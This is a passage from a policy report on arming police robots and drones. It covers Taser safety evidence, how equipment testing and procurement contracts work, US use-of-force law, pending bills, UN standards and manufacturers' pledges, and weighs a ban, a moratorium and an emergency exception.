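The dispute about safety has lasted longer. In 2011 a medical panel of the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, found no conclusive evidence that short exposure to a Taser carries a high risk of serious injury or death for people who are healthy, unstressed and sober. Police often use Tasers on people who are none of these. In 2017 Reuters reported more than 1,000 deaths after police used a Taser. Coroners or medical examiners had cited the weapon as a cause or contributing factor in 153 of them. The company acknowledged only 24 deaths, all from falls or fires rather than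 the shock itself.

Neither total gives a death rate. Most of the deaths Reuters counted also involved other kinds of force, drugs or illness, and police have used Tasers very many times without a death. Axon itself warns that its weapons can kill.

Individual weapons can also perform differently than advertised. In 2008 the Canadian broadcaster CBC had a laboratory test 41 Tasers that police had used, and four delivered more current than the maker's specifications allowed. The company replied that the testers should have run a routine spark test on each weapon first. But police who skip that test would have the same problem, so testers should handle equipment the way its users do.

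Axon's older Tasers fired two probes at once, and the shock worked poorly if they landed too close together. The Taser 10, introduced in 2023, fires its probes one at a time so that the officer can space them out. The Los Angeles figures therefore do not apply to it, and new data on its performance in the field have to be collected.

### What carries over to robots

These cases came to light because something appeared to have gone wrong, so they don't show how often vendors mislead the police. They are useful because a robot buyer could repeat the same mistakes. A contract that counts only the times a robot failed to stop would repeat the flaw in New York's formula, which ignored false alerts, and would reward a vendor whose robot stops constantly. A Taser mounted on a robot would still sometimes fail, and an awkward firing angle or delayed video would probably make it fail more often.

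Outsiders would find it harder to expose a false claim about robots than one about gunshot detectors, because they would have fewer cases to study. New York's auditors had 940 gunshot alerts from a single month. A department that sends in a robot 20 times a year would need 47 years to produce as many cases. Errors in the field are also more dangerous, because a robot that fires at the wrong person may kill them, whereas an unfounded gunshot alert took New York officers about 20 minutes to investigate. The evidence on police robots therefore has to come mainly from tests done before anyone uses them.

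### Obstacle courses for response robots

The most developed tests come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. It has used money from the Department of Homeland Security to design test courses for robots that search wreckage or handle bombs. ASTM International, a private standards body, has published many of these courses as standard test methods.

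Each course tests one ability. A robot may have to climb stairs, cross a gap, drive over wooden blocks of different heights or find its way through a maze with a sloping floor. Other courses test whether the operator can read an eye chart through the robot's camera, or measure how far the robot can go before the radio link fails, both in the open and behind an obstacle. In similar tests for drones, the pilot has to line up the camera with targets at the bottom of buckets.

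The operator controls the robot without seeing it directly. A test administrator counts and times the successful repetitions, and a robot that gets stuck or needs someone to touch it fails that repetition. Several methods require 80% confidence that the robot succeeds at least 80% of the time. A robot can meet this standard with no failures in 10 repetitions, one in 20 or three in 30.

These tests are good for comparing robots because every vendor's machine is tested on the same stairs. They also expose problems that a sales demonstration would hide. But the passing standard is low for anything that could kill. A robot that failed one time in ten would still complete ten repetitions without failing about 35% of the time. An expert operator chosen by the vendor may also do much better than an officer who practises twice a year.

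The published test methods, which were not designed to test weapons, score movement, vision, handling and radio range. They do not score how quickly an emergency stop works or whether a payload disarms when the link fails. The radio tests measure how far a legitimate command can travel, but do not send the robot a false one. Testers could adapt the courses by cutting the signal when the robot is halfway up the standard staircase and measuring how far it then moves. A harmless indicator light in place of the weapon would show when the arming circuit switches off.

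### Government assessments and approved lists

Homeland Security also runs a programme called SAVER, which assesses equipment for emergency services. Experienced responders choose the criteria, try the products in realistic tasks and score them on capability, usability, ease of deployment, maintenance and cost. They can discover problems a laboratory engineer might miss, such as a touchscreen that doesn't work with gloves on, but they are much less likely to find a hidden remote-access service.

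CJTTEC's federally funded brief on four-legged robots can also help police plan a purchase, though it says that including a product is not a "recommendation, endorsement, or validation of product claims". Its statements about reliability are general. It warns that a robot dog may malfunction during a deployment, and elsewhere suggests that robot dogs may be less prone than other robots to accidents requiring human help. Both could be true, but a buyer would need failure rates for particular models to check.

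Drones have stricter vetting. The best-known scheme is the Blue UAS list, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit started in 2020. To get on the list, a drone must comply with a federal ban on certain Chinese parts and pass a cybersecurity review. Many police departments use the list, although it was written for the armed forces.

The security review makes the list more relevant to takeover than any obstacle course. However, checking where parts come from doesn't show whether they are secure, since an American circuit board can run badly written software. The vetting also doesn't test whether a pilot can tell an attacker from a student, or whether someone in the building can ground the drone. If a department adds a payload after the review, the drone is no longer in the configuration that passed.

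| Scheme | Control of a weapon | Emergency stop | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST and ASTM courses | Not tested | Not scored | Not tested |
| SAVER assessments | Not a standard criterion | Only if the evaluators choose to include it | Not a standard criterion |
| CJTTEC's brief on robot dogs | No product tests | No product tests | No product tests |
| Blue UAS list | Not tested | Not the purpose of the vetting | Partly, through a cybersecurity review |

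A police department that wanted to arm a ground robot would therefore find no public scheme that tests the whole system. The closest models are military, such as the US standards for munition fuzes, which require at least two independent safety features to prevent accidental arming. A laboratory could apply the same principle to a police robot if someone commissioned the work.

### What a contract can require

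Buyers have the most influence over a vendor before they sign. The table lists six terms a department could ask for. The costs are rough estimates based on $2,000 a day for a security specialist and $60 an hour for an officer.

| Term | What the vendor or tester has to do | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting data | Hand over complete test results, including failures, for the model and software on sale | Little if the results exist, plus a few days for someone to analyse them |
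| Independent security test | Try to take over, jam and alter the robot | $60,000 for two specialists over three weeks |
| Notice of flaws | Warn the department within a fixed number of days and give a date for the fix | Staff time to read the warning and install the fix |
| Logs | Record commands, stops, faults and lost signals in a form that the department can read by itself | Storage and perhaps some new software |
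| Retesting after updates | Repeat the stop and signal-loss trials, and check the changed software | $3,000 for 100 trials by two officers, and $10,000 for a week's security work |
| Liability for false claims | Refund the price and pay for resulting harm | A higher price or an insurance premium |

These terms are more useful when a tester can check them. "Encrypted and secure" is too vague to test. A better requirement is that the robot must reject every command from a controller that the department has not authorised. For supporting data, a buyer could borrow wording from the settlement with Evolv, which requires tests that qualified people have conducted and evaluated "in an objective manner", using methods that their profession accepts as reliable.

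The contract should also require the department, or a public body acting for it, to choose and pay the independent tester. The vendor can correct factual errors in the draft, but the tester should publish a list of every change the vendor asked for. This would have made it much harder to remove unfavourable results from a report such as the one on Evolv's scanner. The tester may need to keep the details of an unfixed flaw secret for a while, but can still publicly report that the robot failed.

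A contract that requires vendors to report flaws also needs a deadline for fixing them, because vendors can be slow, as Unitree was with the UniPwn flaw. If a flaw lets someone take over the robot and the vendor hasn't fixed it within, say, 60 days, the contract could let the department return the robot. Until the flaw is fixed, the department would have to stop using the robot or disconnect the affected part.

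Refund terms matter because a regulator may not be able to recover the buyer's money. Ferguson explains that in 2021 the US Supreme Court stopped the FTC from using the law behind the Evolv case to recover money for past violations. The settlement therefore released some schools from future payments but did not return what they had paid. Under general contract law, a buyer deceived about something important can cancel and seek its money back, but may have to prove the deception in court. A clause requiring a refund if the robot fails a defined test is quicker and does not require proof that anyone lied.

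Penalties also have to be large enough to matter. SoundThinking says that its New York contracts set "stringent" performance criteria and carry financial penalties for missing them, but a vendor can easily absorb a credit worth 4% of a borough's annual bill. For an armed robot, a failed disarming test should cost the vendor money and end the department's permission to use the weapon.

None of these terms would have helped much in Dallas, where officers armed a robot that its maker had not sold as a weapon. A vendor can reasonably refuse liability for such a modification. A department that receives a war-surplus robot would have to commission and pay for the tests itself.

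### Who pays, and why vendors agree or refuse

A $60,000 security test costs about eleven times as much as the Unitree robot that police in Topeka bought for $5,360. No small department would pay for such a test alone. But most of the testing covers software that every buyer of the same model shares. If the 60 or so teams that use Spot split the bill, each would pay about $1,000. Each department would still need to check its own passwords, tablets and network settings.

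A state police agency or a group of cities that buys equipment jointly could arrange such a test. So could an insurer that covers many small towns, since it would have to pay if a robot injured someone. Federal grants could also pay for testing. City of Sacramento (2025) budgeted $491,879 from the US Justice Department's Byrne grants toward a gunshot detection contract. Setting aside 5% of that grant money would provide about $24,600, enough for a share of a large security test or several smaller tests after updates.

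Sacramento bought its system without competitive bidding because it judged that no other vendor offered a suitable product. A department that can't threaten to buy elsewhere has little power to insist on terms the vendor doesn't want. If 30 departments bought jointly, the vendor would risk losing a much larger sale by refusing their terms.

Vendors have legitimate reasons to resist outside testing and unlimited liability. A test could expose trade secrets, and a published flaw could help an attacker before customers install the fix. Unlimited liability for a $5,000 robot could bankrupt a small company, or drive it out of the police market and leave buyers with fewer choices. A contract can address most of these concerns by limiting who sees the software, delaying publication of technical details and capping damages at a level that an insurer will cover. If a vendor refuses outside testing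 even under those conditions, the department has a good reason not to buy its robot.

Other vendors accept tests because the results help them sell. If every vendor makes the same security claims, a company that has spent heavily on security loses business to cheaper rivals. An outside test lets it prove that its product is more secure. Evolv said in its reply to the FTC that it had consistently encouraged customers to test products independently, and SoundThinking says it welcomes accountability. Buyers can hold both companies to these statements by requiring tests in the contract. The Policing Project would go further and require independent testing and supporting data for all police robots.

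### When a certificate gives false assurance

More testing could also make matters worse. A commander who sees a certificate may stop asking about things the test didn't cover. The West Point cadets' response to the "extensively tested" label suggests that even trained people can make this mistake. After an accident, the department may also cite the certificate as proof that it took enough care.

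Evolv's Express scanner shows how this might happen. The Department of Homeland Security had given Express a designation under the SAFETY Act, a 2002 law that limits a seller's liability if its anti-terrorism product fails in an attack. Evolv cited the designation in the statement announcing its settlement with the FTC. Homeland Security does consider a product's effectiveness before granting the status, but a school can't tell from the designation what share of knives the scanner will find. Homeland Security gave the same designation to a second Evolv product, a bag scanner, in June 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). Evolv had also claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its technology, but the BBC found that this was untrue, according to Computing's *FTC moves against AI scanner company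 over deceptive claims*.

The objection is strong against a general seal of approval, especially one the vendor pays for, but much weaker against a narrow certificate that gives the robot's model, software version and payload, the number of trials and failures, and the name of whoever paid. A buyer could see from it that the tester had tried the robot only with a camera, or that the vendor had updated the software twice since. The certificate should expire when the payload or the relevant software changes. Officers who use the robot should get the page listing what nobody tested, because they might otherwise rely on something untested.

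## What laws, police policies and company terms require

An American court would apply the same constitutional test to police force used through a robot as to force used by an officer with a pistol, because constitutional law has no separate test for robots. The Supreme Court developed the existing test in two cases about officers who were close to the people they hurt.

### Who has to be in danger

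In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer had shot an unarmed 15-year-old who was climbing a fence to escape after a burglary. The Supreme Court ruled that police may not kill a suspect merely to prevent an escape. They need good reason to believe that the suspect threatens serious physical harm, "either to the officer or to others". In *Graham v. Connor* (1989), police had injured a diabetic man after mistaking his medical emergency for a crime. The Court ruled that any force police use must be objectively reasonable. Courts weigh how serious the crime was, whether the suspect posed an immediate threat to anyone, and whether he resisted or fled. They take the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene and allow for split-second decisions.

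Elizabeth Joh points out in *Policing Police Robots* that this test assumes the officer may be afraid. Courts often accept that an officer feared for his life, even if the fear was mistaken. A person who steers a robot from behind a wall has no such fear. A suspect who shoots at the robot endangers only property, and Joh concludes that a robot that is legally property should have no right to defend itself against a person.

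A remote operator is not in danger, but a threat to other people can also justify lethal force. A man holding a gun to a hostage's head poses the same immediate threat whether police send a robot or an officer. Police would struggle to justify killing him if he were alone in a locked house with everyone else out of range, however serious his crime.

Dallas falls between these two cases. Micah Johnson could have fired again at any moment, but the police had contained him and might have been able to pull their officers further back. Federal courts generally don't require police to choose the least harmful option, so the possibility of waiting would not by itself have made the killing unconstitutional. The grand jury declined to bring criminal charges, but no court appears to have ruled on whether the killing met the constitutional test.

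The Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Barnes v. Felix* strengthens the argument for waiting. The Court unanimously rejected some lower courts' practice of looking only at the moment when the officer was in danger. Judges must also consider what led up to it. With a robot, that could include the hours commanders had to plan and their choice to send an armed machine instead of an unarmed one. The Court left open whether police lose their justification if they created the danger themselves.

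The "officer on the scene" standard is also hard to apply because the operator may be in a van or in another city. A court would probably ask what a reasonable officer would have concluded from the same screen, and a reasonable officer would know the limits of the picture. If a department had measured a half-second delay and still let its operators fire at moving people, a lawyer could use the measurement against it. A lawyer could also challenge a department for never measuring the delay.

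States can set stricter rules. Since 2020, California has required deadly force to be necessary in defence of human life, as well as reasonable. An operator who could safely have waited would find it harder to prove that force was necessary.

### When everyone blames someone else

Suppose an operator orders an armed robot to hold its fire, but it fires and kills a hostage. The operator says the robot ignored the command, the department says it followed the manual, and the vendor says the department changed the settings. Joh asked in 2016 whether to blame the robot, the manufacturer, the software engineer or the operator. The hostage's family could bring several legal claims, each of which would face a different obstacle.

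If a police robot fires because of a malfunction, a federal civil rights claim against its operator could fail. The Fourth Amendment restricts seizures, and the Supreme Court held in *Brower v. County of Inyo* (1989) that a seizure requires force that police apply intentionally. A shot that nobody ordered may not qualify. The plaintiff would then have to prove conduct that "shocks the conscience", which is much harder.

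Even if the operator chose to fire, qualified immunity may prevent the family from recovering damages. This doctrine protects officers unless earlier cases had clearly established that what they did was unlawful, and almost no earlier cases involve robots.

Federal law doesn't make a city automatically liable for what its officers do. The family of someone killed by a police robot would have to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the death, or that the city was deliberately indifferent to the need for training. Ordinary carelessness is not enough, but arming a robot without ever testing its emergency stop might be.

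The vendor faces claims under state product liability law, for example over a defective design or a missing warning. Its usual defence is that the buyer altered the product. That defence is strong when police have armed a bomb-disposal robot themselves, but much weaker for Mithril, which supplies the drone, the pepper gel and the pilot together. A court would also have to decide whether a Mithril pilot defending a public school acts on behalf of the state. If not, the constitutional limits on force may not apply, though ordinary negligence and assault law would.

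The family can sue all three at once, but the defendants hold the command records it needs to show what went wrong. The Policing Project's *Force*, the weapons section of its framework for regulating police robots, suggests that a task force propose removing immunity when reckless or negligent conduct with an armed robot injures someone. This would help most after a malfunction, because the family could win by proving carelessness.

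### Statutes and bills

Lawmakers have mostly regulated what a robot may carry and who approves it, not how reliably anyone can control it.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Effect on police | Duty to test the controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 481 | In force since 2022 | They need local approval of a policy on robots and drones | None |
| North Dakota drone law | In force since 2015 | No lethal weapons on drones | None |
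| Section 363 of the 2018 FAA law | In force | No dangerous weapons on drones without the FAA's permission | None |
| Massachusetts H.5444 | Passed the House; no sign of a Senate vote | Armed robots only for bomb disposal, destroying property in an emergency, and related training | None, though regulations could add one |
| New York S.3133 | Introduced in 2025; no sign of passage | Almost the same as in Massachusetts | None |
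| New York City Introduction 871 | Introduced in April 2026; no sign of passage | No armed robots | None |
| Federal Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act | Introduced in both houses; no sign of passage | Less-lethal drones against active shooters | A process for validating weapons |

California's AB 481, the law behind the debates in Oakland and San Francisco, requires the local politicians who govern a police department to approve a written policy in public before the department buys or uses a robot. They must also find that no reasonable alternative would keep people as safe. The policy must include the manufacturer's description of the product, so the city council receives the vendor's claims, but nobody has to check them.

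The law also depends on police following their policies. Lipton and Hussain (2026) argue in *EFF to San Francisco Police* that the city's police have expanded their drone use faster than their written policy allows and have evaded local and state oversight.

In 2024 California's legislature tried to go further by passing AB 2681, which would have banned making, selling or operating a robot with a weapon. No legislator voted against it, according to ACLU California Action (2024). Police groups objected at the last minute that the bill had no exception for them, Audacy reports, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In his *AB 2681 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to drive armed, barricaded suspects into the open with less-lethal force. Police in Lubbock did this with tear gas the same month, then pinned the man down with the robot.

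The Massachusetts bill has advanced furthest. The House passed it on 20 May 2026 with one vote against, and it went to the Senate's budget committee the next day, according to LegiScan's *Relative to civil rights and technology* (2026). The formal session ended on 31 July. The legislature can still pass the bill in an informal session before it lapses in January 2027, but a single objection can block it there.

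The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would allow police to destroy property with an armed robot when there is an imminent threat of death or serious injury, but not to use the robot on a person. News reports have made this exception sound broader. The Daily Hampshire Gazette wrote that police could still use weaponised robots for bomb disposal or "imminent threats". Repeating what police did in Dallas would be a crime punishable by at least 18 months in custody. The ban also covers tear gas and other weapons designed to incapacitate. The bill forbids anyone, including police, to physically restrain a person with a robot, so pinning a man down, as in Lubbock, would also be illegal.

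The explosion in Dixmont is a harder case. Police blew open a house with a man inside, but they could argue that they were only destroying property, and the exception doesn't require the building to be empty.

The bill also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its training exception refers to the clause on destroying property and to the exception itself, but not to the clause on bomb disposal. Read literally, the bill would let a bomb squad use an armed robot on a bomb but not train with the robot for that task.

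Each quarter, police would have to report every use of an armed robot, including its target and the legal reason. They would not have to report faults or lost signals. The state's public safety secretary would write detailed regulations, which could require tests.

The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) has nearly the same exceptions but would impose civil penalties of $25,000 to $100,000 instead of prison. An injured person could sue the police agency. The bill sets basic damages of only $500 to $2,000, although a court could add punitive damages.

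A New York City Council bill, summarised in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 871* (2026), would stop the city's police from using armed robots, or using any robot in a way substantially likely to cause physical injury. The second ban could cover force like that used in Lubbock. The council considered a similar bill five years earlier, and Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* (2021) recommended it as a model for other places. NYPD policy already keeps weapons off the department's three tactical robots, but the department could change this without a council vote.

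North Dakota's law allows less-lethal weapons on police drones. The bill at first barred all weapons, but a lobbyist friendly to police and the drone industry had it changed at the last minute, according to the ACLU of Massachusetts. Virginia's stricter law bars state and local agencies from using weaponised drones, with a narrow exception for a space and naval site. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* mentions a Montana proposal that would also apply to local police.

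The federal FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 bans flying a drone armed with a "dangerous weapon" without FAA authorisation (Section 363). The term covers anything readily capable of causing death or serious bodily injury, so lawyers could dispute whether it includes a Taser. The section does not apply to ground robots, and it may not apply to Mithril's drones, because the FAA generally doesn't regulate indoor flights.

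The proposed Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act would have the FAA run a trial of drones with "nonlethal" weapons for use against active shooters, then write rules under which police could get permission to fly them. Representative Troy Nehls introduced the House version in May 2025 (McNabb, 2025, *Congress Targets Active Shooter Situations with New Deescalation Drone Bill*), and Senator Jim Justice introduced a Senate version in April 2026.

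Bill Sponsor's *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (2026), which reproduces the Senate text, reaffirms section 363. However, it also permits weapons that may meet that section's definition of "dangerous weapon", as long as their makers designed them to incapacitate people while minimising deaths. A weapon's legal category would therefore depend largely on its designers' intent.

The Office of Senator Jim Justice argues that the drones would protect captives, bystanders and suspects as well as officers, and gives a hostage event as an example. But the bill covers only a person who is killing people or trying to, so it would not cover a hostage-taker who has not yet tried to kill anyone. Only police could operate the drones, which would exclude Mithril's pilots.

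This bill comes closest of these measures to requiring a test. The FAA would have to work out how to review and validate the weapons, and assess how well the drones work indoors. The text doesn't mention takeover, lost signals or emergency stops, although the FAA could include them in the safety protocols the bill also requires. The Senate version was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegiList's *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (2026). Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

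### International standards

United Nations standards are stricter than the American test, and one of them explicitly calls for independent testing. Under the UN's Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms (1990), police may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. Governments should also evaluate incapacitating weapons carefully to reduce the danger to bystanders.

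In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote that states should subject less-lethal weapons to "strict independent testing". For school drones, this would mean someone other than Mithril tests the pepper gel and the ramming. The UN human rights office added detailed guidance on these weapons in 2020. Neither the committee's comments nor the guidance is binding. The United States has ratified the treaty, but people can't enforce it directly in American courts.

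Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions until 2016, applied these standards to robots. His 2013 report called for national moratoria on lethal robots that select their own targets. In 2014 he took up the use of remotely controlled and autonomous weapons in policing, which had received much less attention than their use in war. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters who are not threatening anyone at that moment, but police may kill only to protect life, so a department can't justify an armed robot by pointing to military practice.

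International negotiations still focus on war. Guariglia (2026), in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, contrasts the UN's talks on "killer robots" in warfare with the lack of American laws on armed police robots. The talks took place in November 2026 under a convention that applies to armed conflict, so even a binding agreement would not normally cover a police siege. Rules on autonomous weapons would also not cover a robot whose operator chooses the target.

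The European Union's AI Act exempts military and national security uses but not policing, so it can apply to a police robot. It regulates only AI software, so a robot that a person steers with a joystick is outside the Act unless it also has AI functions, such as facial recognition, which the Act restricts heavily. The Act's list of high-risk police uses doesn't mention armed robots. Systems on that list must meet requirements for human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity, but their makers can generally assess their own compliance. The EU's machinery directive, which a new regulation replaces in January 2027, exempts weapons, as well as machines built specially for the police.

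### What companies promise

Where the law sets no limit, the robot's maker may be the only one that does. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged not to weaponise their robots, according to Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026). Boston Dynamics and Unitree make robot dogs that American police use. Ghost Robotics, Remotec and the drone maker Skydio are not among the six.

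The pledge has no penalty for breaking it. Boston Dynamics' terms of sale are stronger because they allow the company to disable a Spot used as a weapon, but only the company can enforce them. A resident who sees police arm a Spot can complain to Boston Dynamics but probably can't sue, because the contract is between the company and the police.

Skydio supplies whole fleets of drones to American police. Its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast in June 2026 that the company had been wrong to give the impression that it would stop the military from arming its drones (Guariglia, 2026, *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*). He called it "ultimately misguided" for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban particular uses.

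The EFF takes this to mean that Skydio will not restrict its customers at all. Bry's answer did not go that far, since the question was about the military. But his reason applies just as well to police, because a company that feels unqualified to overrule a general may feel the same about a police chief.

A company can withdraw a public pledge whenever it likes, because a pledge is not normally a contract with the public. Consumer protection law would probably help only if the company kept advertising the old policy. Terms of sale last longer, since they bind customers who have already bought the robot, but the company can choose not to enforce them or offer the next customer different terms. New owners may also want business that an earlier pledge ruled out, and Boston Dynamics has belonged in turn to Google, SoftBank and Hyundai since 2013.

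Commercial interest has in the past changed what companies are willing to build. According to Joh, iRobot announced an alliance with Taser International in 2007 to put a Taser on its PackBot robot. An iRobot vice president said there was "no way" the company would let the robot use force on its own. Joh points out that this was a company policy, not a technical limit.

Mintz reports that Boston Dynamics testified for the Massachusetts legislation in July 2025, along with two industry groups. One reason for the company's support may be that a law would be harder to withdraw than a company's promise and would also bind competitors that have made no promise.

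### A ban, a moratorium or an exception for emergencies

The EFF wants a law that stops cities from buying armed drones or ground robots and forbids using any police robot to cause bodily harm, including with Tasers, pepper spray or ramming. It considers San Francisco's ban on deadly force by robot too narrow. The best argument for a full ban is that it is easy to check. Anyone can see whether a robot has a weapon mounted on it, whereas showing that an armed robot very rarely fails can take thousands of trials. A ban on lethal weapons alone would also still allow the weapons that police are likely to use most often.

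The drawback, as Newsom described it, is that if police can't send in tear gas by robot, they may have to send officers, who may end up shooting. The EFF's proposal doesn't require tests of a robot's controls. Such tests are less necessary when the robot carries no weapon, but even an unarmed robot can injure someone, so testing the radio link and the emergency stop would still be useful under a ban.

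The Policing Project proposes a moratorium on lethal and less-lethal force by robots. It would bar police from arming a robot, threatening anyone with one or using one in a way reasonably likely to injure a person. During the moratorium, a task force could study the products on sale, set criteria for safety, accuracy and data security, and consult the communities where police would use the robots most often. Max Isaacs, who directs the project's work on technology, told Governing that armed robots might be appropriate in some scenario, but that "the evidence isn't there".

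A moratorium fits the evidence best, since nobody has published a test of a complete armed police robot. Its supporters can also argue that it protects the police, because if one badly controlled weapon killed a bystander, the public could turn against the robots that search wreckage and handle bombs. But a moratorium can last indefinitely if nobody pays for the research, and police would object that people may die in the meantime.

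The moratorium is also the only one of the three positions that comes with compulsory testing. The Policing Project's *Accountability* calls for minimum physical safety standards for robots that work close to people, independent tests of whether robots meet them, and vendor data to support marketing claims. State attorneys general or inspectors general would audit how police use the robots. The standards concern physical safety, so they would still need added tests for takeover and for whether a weapon disarms when the signal is lost.

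The framework is only a proposal, and thousands of separate police agencies would not all adopt it on their own. Joh suggested that the federal government could spread such rules without a law in every state by paying for robots only if a department already had specific guidelines on deadly force. It could attach a testing requirement to the same money.

Some police leaders want permission to use lethal force by robot in extreme emergencies. Their strongest example is a gunman who is killing people behind a door that officers can't get through alive. Waiting would let him kill more people, and storming the room would get officers killed too. A robot might end the attack by killing only the attacker. Under a strict ban, the commander would have to choose between breaking the law and letting people die. Supporters add that such cases are very rare, and the Policing Project notes that supporters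 often deny having any current plan to arm a robot.

Policies that allow police robots to use lethal force only as a last resort rely most heavily on the controls, because a commander who has run out of other options has no alternative if the robot fails. Yet these policies have so far done the least to have the controls checked. San Francisco's policy of November 2022 limited who could authorise lethal force and when, but did not require anyone to test the robot's radio link, emergency stop or explosive charge.

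A better version would permit only combinations of robot, weapon and radio link that an independent tester had already tried, and would require the city council to receive the results in advance. Police would have to admit long before an emergency that they were preparing to kill with a robot. They could also no longer improvise an armed robot during a siege, as police in Dallas did.
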